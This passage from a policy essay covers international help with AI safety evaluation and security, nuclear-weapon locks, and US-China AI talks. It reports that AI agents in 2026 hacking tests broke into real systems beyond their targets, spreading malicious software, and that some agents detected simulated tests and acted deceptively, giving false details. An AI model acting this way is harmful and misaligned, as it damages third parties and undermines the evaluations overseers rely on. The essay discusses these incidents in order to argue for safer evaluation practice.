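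The judges were less reliable with agents. They disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that these languages belong to countries with little or no control over the test. The second test fits their argument less well. The judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that part of the exercise, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with the most disagreement.

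### What Kenya, India and Singapore have gained

Singapore is the clearest example of a small country that became a leading evaluator. It helped lead all three joint tests and ran two of them on Moonshot, its free testing software. Among the papers published around the Seoul meeting was one by its institute on how to test a complete AI product rather than the model alone. But Singapore is rich and already had strong universities, so a donor cannot expect the same result everywhere.

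Kenya joined with less capacity, and its role has grown over time. In the second test, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking results. Each report lists four authors from Kenya and twelve from Singapore. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either test. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and set the rules for scoring them.

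Adan and colleagues describe this as extractive, meaning that Kenya supplied work for a test that others controlled. That seems too harsh, because Canada, which is far richer, has no record of running a model either, and both countries may have agreed to their roles. Kenya can also do more with the results than the word suggests. The prompts from the second test are publicly available through Moonshot, and anyone can download Gemma 2. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up

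27 billion weights × 2 bytes = 54 gigabytes

which fits on one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kenya could therefore repeat part of the test on a single rented chip without asking anyone. Adan and colleagues note that its institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. A donor could fix that fairly cheaply. They also recommend that each member lead at least one part of a joint test and get direct access to the models. For Kenya, an obvious choice would be fraud in Kiswahili.

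India was not on the network's list of members in July 2026, although its government had announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with plans to spread the research among universities. The network's members tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institution, even though hundreds of millions of people speak these languages. In Southeast Asia, the ASEAN countries backed plans for a regional AI safety network in October 2025, but it is unclear whether that network has tested any models. The UN and China mostly offer training and help with general AI development.

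The closest equivalent to an AI evaluation institute in the original threat reduction program was a public health laboratory, the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia. The Pentagon paid for the center, which opened in 2011 and identifies dangerous infections. Georgia's public health agency runs it and used it to test for Covid-19 in 2020. A country needs such a laboratory for its own patients, so it has a stronger reason to maintain it than Russian sites had to maintain American cameras. Outsiders can check a health laboratory's work by sending it unlabelled samples, and a donor could similarly check a new AI institute by having it evaluate a model the donor had already tested. But an AI institute needs developers to give it access to their models, while a health laboratory can get samples from patients who come to clinics. Russia has also spent years accusing the Tbilisi laboratory of working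 on biological weapons, and an AI institute with American money and secret test sets could face similar accusations.

### Who gets early access to American models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a procedure for giving the US government early access to AI models (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the procedure covers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for officials to design the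 framework. The partners are supposed to promote innovation and help secure critical infrastructure, such as power grids, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Developers do not have to take part, and the order does not require a licence to release a model. But it could create a queue for access, with the US government first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. An institute in Nairobi or New Delhi that is not a trusted partner might have to wait until the model is on sale, when its findings can no longer influence the release. A developer could still make a separate agreement with a foreign institute, though it might hesitate to give another government access before its own.

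The US government can also take access away. Transformer reports that in 2026 the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and that senior officials later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A foreign institute that had built its program around those models could have lost access to them because of a dispute it had no part in.

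Unlike other donors, the United States can offer a foreign institute a place among the trusted partners. This would cost the United States almost nothing and could be worth more to the institute than a large supply of chips. The institute would need to keep unreleased findings secret, so a donor might first pay for vetting and secure computers.

### Does evaluation transfer better than security?

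Helping a country evaluate models has some clear advantages over helping it secure weights. AISI's test software, Inspect, is free, as is Moonshot, and a new institute can adapt either one instead of writing its own. A government can use the results itself, for instance to choose a chatbot for a health service, so it has a reason to keep paying for evaluations after the donor leaves. It also doesn't have to show the donor where its own defences are weak.

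Because open models quickly catch up with closed ones, guarding a model is less worthwhile but learning to test models is more useful. An institute that can test models can evaluate each new open one without the developer's permission. It can also switch off the safeguards or retrain the model, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

The main argument against building this capacity is that much of the work would duplicate AISI's. If Mythos Preview can take over a practice network in London, it can presumably do so in Nairobi, and Kenya would gain little by repeating the test. Governments have some reason to want their own results, because they may not trust a test by a country that is promoting its own companies. But for hacking and biological weapons, it would usually be cheaper to give these governments AISI's findings and enough training to question the findings. Local testing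 adds more where results depend on the country, as they do for languages, common types of fraud and the software that government ministries use.

Some of the most important tests can't be shared freely. In a paper published around the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold test sets on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with methods for defeating safeguards. Sharing this material with another government could expose it to others. Evaluation skill is also hard to transfer, and an inexperienced team may wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

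Evaluators also have to get their findings to someone who can act on them, which is difficult even in Washington. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models a few days before the model went offline, but its results had little influence on what happened. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, though its July tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did become public. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

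The joint tests have a similar weakness. In the second one, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, which would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them. But the published report identifies them only as Model A and Model B, so the ministry could not tell which one to buy. France's institute has advised evaluators with little money to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Donors therefore have good reason to pay first for tests that a ministry has requested.

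The capacity to evaluate models seems easier to transfer than weight security, at least for open-weight models and products the recipient is about to use. For unreleased frontier models, a donor can pay for an institute's staff and equipment, but the institute may still have nothing to test.

### When a test reaches real systems

Testing can cause harm. During hacking tests in 2026, several models attacked systems beyond their practice targets. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

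These companies know their own models better than anyone and can afford good security engineers. An institute with eight staff would probably make more mistakes, and a donor that built hacking ranges in many countries would multiply the chances. Suppose that each range has a 2 percent chance per year of letting a model reach a real system. With ten ranges, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

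1 − 0.98¹⁰ = about 18 percent

A single test range shared by ten countries would carry less risk than ten separate ranges, provided it did not run ten times as many tests as each of them would. The donor could also afford to staff it properly. Countries could take turns using it, and their evaluators would learn from its permanent staff.

New institutes could begin with tests that cannot affect the outside world. In the third joint test, the agents' tools only simulated sending money or posting messages, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. However, some agents detected the simulation. One filled in an application with false personal details and then wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use, so institutes will eventually need more realistic tests.

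For those, the donor should pay for someone to watch the model during the test and stop it if necessary, as well as for the equipment. It should also require the institute to quickly warn anyone affected. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal, and a small institute that feared losing its funding might take longer. The agreement would need to say who pays for damage in a third country. Under terms like those Russia accepted in 1992, the recipient would pay, which would discourage finance ministries from agreeing to host a range.

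Open-weight models are easier to obtain than closed ones and easier to contain. An institute can run one on its own chips without an internet connection, whereas testing a closed model on the developer's servers requires an outside connection. A donor's first hacking range abroad should therefore test open-weight models offline.

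## When help with safety also passes on capability

The United States has mostly refused to share permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons, even though a device that only stops a weapon from working should be among the safest things to give another country. Officials worried about what else a country would learn from the locks, and what it might do with weapons it felt it could control. Both worries apply to AI, and they count against the premise that help does not itself spread the danger.

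### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The first locks were switches that kept the arming circuit open until someone entered a short code. Later locks take longer codes, disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and sit so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have to wreck the weapon to bypass them.

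The improvements made the locks harder to share. An engineer can explain a switch without describing the bomb, but explaining a lock built into the firing system means describing that system too. He might also reveal how to defeat the locks on American weapons.

The United States was open about the simple kind of lock. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. The Soviet Union later fitted locks, though it is unclear how much American hints influenced this. The United States decided against sharing the later kind of lock with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that the United States had instead given Pakistan almost $100 million worth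 of less sensitive help, such as helicopters and night-vision goggles.

American officials had another reason to refuse Pakistan, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had more control over them. This could make locks harmful even if they revealed no secrets, because

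risk with locks ÷ risk without = (1 − share of accidents prevented) × growth in weapons kept ready

If locks prevented half of all unauthorized launches but Pakistan kept three times as many weapons ready, the risk would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was before. These numbers are invented, and Pakistan might have raised its readiness anyway, in which case the locks would only have reduced the risk.

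### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) tries to explain why the United States shared some nuclear safety technology and withheld the rest. Other explanations focus on the political drawbacks of sharing and the risk of proliferation. Ding also considers how complex the technology is.

A donor can explain a simple safety device with a drawing or a speech. Passing on a complex one takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't fully write down. The engineer teaching it has to answer questions as they come up, and any answer might reveal a secret about the weapon. Scientists who have worked together for years know which subjects to avoid and can better judge whether a question is about safety or espionage. Ding therefore expects complex safety technology to pass only between countries whose scientists already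 cooperate closely. He tests this on four cases, using interviews and archives.

| Country | Period | Technology | Contact between weapons scientists | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

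American and Russian weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to share information about warhead safety and security. Contact with China's weapons laboratories started later and broke down around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The pattern fits Ding's argument, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of scientific contact from everything else that differed. Russia already had a huge arsenal and little to learn about building warheads, so sharing with it was less risky. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits how the United States may help with such a country's weapons. Governments also tend to let their weapons scientists meet when relations are good, so contact may reflect a government's willingness to share rather than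 cause it.

China is a difficult case for Ding's claim about trust. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear science and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Yet this contact did not get China the locks. Perhaps it was the wrong kind of contact, but the theory is hard to test if we can decide that only afterwards. Ding's distinction between simple and complex devices seems better supported than his claim about trust.

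In 1962 the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had hardly any contact, and the locks were simple enough to describe in a speech. RAND draws the broader lesson that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the locks with the Soviet Union, but that sounds more like Russia in the 1990s.

If Ding is right, the case for AI assistance rests on two conflicting premises, that the donor should work closely with foreign experts and that it should avoid spreading dangerous abilities. Engineers who work together long enough to pass on a difficult safety method will probably also pass on some of what they know about building better models.

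### Four areas of AI safety research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for work that rivals could share without much of this leakage. They consider three kinds of risk. Joint research may advance dangerous capabilities, either for everyone or mainly for the rival. It may expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid that the researchers want to protect. It may also give a partner a chance to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software both sides use.

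| Research area | Example | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors see too much; hidden backdoors | Well suited |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | One side bends the standard to its own interests | Well suited |
| Infrastructure | Sharing chips or research software | Partners use it to build stronger models | Harder |
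| Evaluation | Testing a model's hacking ability | Tests reveal secrets or help improve the model | Harder |

Verification is less likely to pass on capability because it can be limited to checking a claim that one side has already made. An inspector who asks whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset learns less than one who asks what data the developer used. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over one another's territory but limits their sensors to an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center could still notice how its security works, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

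Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Their weakness is political, because governments and companies have long used technical standards to their own advantage.

The risk of sharing infrastructure varies a lot. Free test software such as Britain's Inspect passes on little capability, whereas a shared cluster of chips can be used to train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. The risk of cooperating on evaluation varies too, and Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in rivals comparing how often models produce false or biased answers. They do not recommend avoiding the two harder areas. Their verdicts are reasoned judgments rather than measurements, and they do not consider how much good each kind of cooperation would do, which a donor would also need to know.

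### Guarding weights and testing for weapons knowledge

Bucknall and colleagues treat standards for guarding model weights as a kind of protocol. They think rivals could cooperate on encryption methods, specialised hardware for protecting models, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a developer's security is adequate without seeing the weights. Each developer would keep its actual defences secret.

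A donor that pays for security upgrades at a particular developer has to go further. The upgrades would hardly make the developer's model more capable, so the first risk is small. They might still strengthen the developer, because it could keep its discoveries from competitors for longer. Good security might also lead the developer to train a model that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to hold. American officials had a similar fear about Pakistan and its missiles.

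How much the donor exposes depends on the security level. Most measures at RAND's levels 2 and 3, such as limiting who can copy the model weights, are already public knowledge. At levels 4 and 5, the donor would be teaching defences against the best state hackers, and the recipient would learn which defences work and perhaps which fail. If the recipient were China, American intelligence agencies would also object that the donor was shutting them out of Chinese laboratories. For a friendly country at the lower levels, help with weight security passes the test fairly easily, apart from the chance that someone on the donor's team leaves a backdoor.

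Evaluations are harder to share when they concern weapons. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, evaluators write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, and an answer key. An amateur with a stolen copy would learn which steps matter and how to get past them.

Another problem with hacking tests is that a developer can use a practice network that automatically scores a model's attacks to train the model. The developer runs thousands of attempts, then adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. RAND warns that a rival could use evaluations in this way. Even the instructions that evaluators give a model can be valuable. Evaluators use phrases such as "think step by step" to bring out a model's full ability, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built that phrase into some of their own systems.

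A donor can help without handing over the most sensitive material. It can use harmless topics to teach general methods, such as how to choose a sample size or spot a broken test. It can share its verdict on a model that both countries use. If the recipient has its own model, the donor could run the secret test on it, but the recipient would have to give the donor access. Early experiments suggest that a sealed computing environment could run a test while keeping its questions private. If the technology proves reliable enough, an institute in Nairobi could use a biological weapons test without being able to copy it.

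### How much to share with a rival

The case for sharing technical safety methods with a rival is that an accident in its laboratories could hurt everyone. If American researchers found a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself onto other computers without permission, the United States would be safer if Chinese developers used it too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety than any other country.

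RAND's commentary recommends discussing risk management and incident reporting rather than technical matters, arguing that safety methods often make AI more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score better. This method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to promote the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Research into what happens inside models has also, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers cope with a shortage of advanced chips. Discussing incident reporting carries less risk, and the United States might learn from it, because all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of reporting when RAND published the commentary in January 2025.

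Feedback training is not the best example of something to withhold, because developers everywhere have known about it for years. The commentary also addresses the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, arguing that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Neither side of that exchange settles whether to share. If the rival would find the method later by itself, sharing brings forward both the safety and the added strength:

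net benefit = months saved × (monthly gain in safety − monthly cost of the rival's added strength)

Suppose sharing a method with a rival reduces the donor's expected damage by $40 million a month but strengthens the rival in ways that cost the donor $100 million a month. The donor loses by sharing it, whether the rival would have needed three months or twelve to find it. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that make AI safer without making it more useful, because they add little to the rival's strength and the rival has less commercial reason to look for them.

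Other officials oppose giving rivals anything that strengthens their AI, and current American policy is close to that position. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A donor that cannot tell which safety methods will have other uses might reasonably withhold them all.

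But a lead does not protect a country from accidents, at home or abroad. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). That was plainly wrong by November, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Refusing to discuss even incident reporting would also give up a benefit that has almost no downside. The middle position seems right for China, though it is too strict for allies and for countries with no prospect of reaching the frontier, because the donor has less to lose if they become more capable.

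### What the recipient fears

Security help starts with a search for weaknesses. When a donor's team reports how it stole a dummy file, it also describes how to steal the real one. The recipient has to trust that nobody will pass the report to the donor's intelligence services. That is a lot to ask when the donor is the United States, because the National Security Agency helps protect American networks and also breaks into foreign ones.

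The nuclear programs had similar trouble. Russia, for example, kept American teams out of many of the buildings they had come to protect. Sanger and Broad reported that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons, so Pakistan might have refused the locks even if Washington had offered them.

Such suspicions may be reasonable. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see talks on AI safety as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. In Washington, this is a good argument for the talks, but a Chinese security official would see it as a reason to send people who know very little about China's AI work.

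A donor can avoid the problem by sharing an idea and letting the recipient build its own version. The Soviet Union made its own locks, so it didn't have to worry about American parts. A developer could likewise follow published advice on limiting outgoing data without letting outsiders into its server room. For more difficult work, it could hire testers from a third country, keep their full report and tell the donor only whether it had passed.

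These arrangements make it harder for the donor to check what its help achieved. A one-word verdict from a tester chosen by the recipient is only slightly better than the written statements that American teams sometimes accepted from Russian site directors. The donor could insist on approving the testers and the method beforehand, but it can still find out less about what it paid for when the recipient is more afraid of espionage.

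### The AI channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed on new AI talks in Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

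On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than AI. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement also did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

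The consultant Paul Triolo told the US-funded Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But he said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, a government may not know there is anything to warn the other about, as the slow warning about the Medicare intrusion shows.

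In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists other topics he has mentioned, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries, as unsecured Soviet uranium did.

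Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November.

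All of this is communication rather than assistance. The announcements include no money, equipment, security upgrades or access to either side's models, and American law still bars the State Department's threat reduction office from helping China. The incident channel is close to what RAND recommended. An exchange on testing would come closest to assistance, and its risk would depend on what officials compared. They could safely compare how long developers should test a model before release, but if they compared hacking tests, each side might learn how to train a model that is better at hacking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

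Contact between experts may outlast official cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford center's work with Chinese nuclear specialists from 2014 to 2020 on subjects including protection against nuclear terrorism. The American and Chinese governments have since stopped their official cooperation on nuclear security. But in July 2026 specialists from both countries met for two days at the training center outside Beijing that the governments had opened together ten years earlier, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). If Ding is right about trust, AI researchers would need years of similar meetings before either country could safely teach the other anything complicated.
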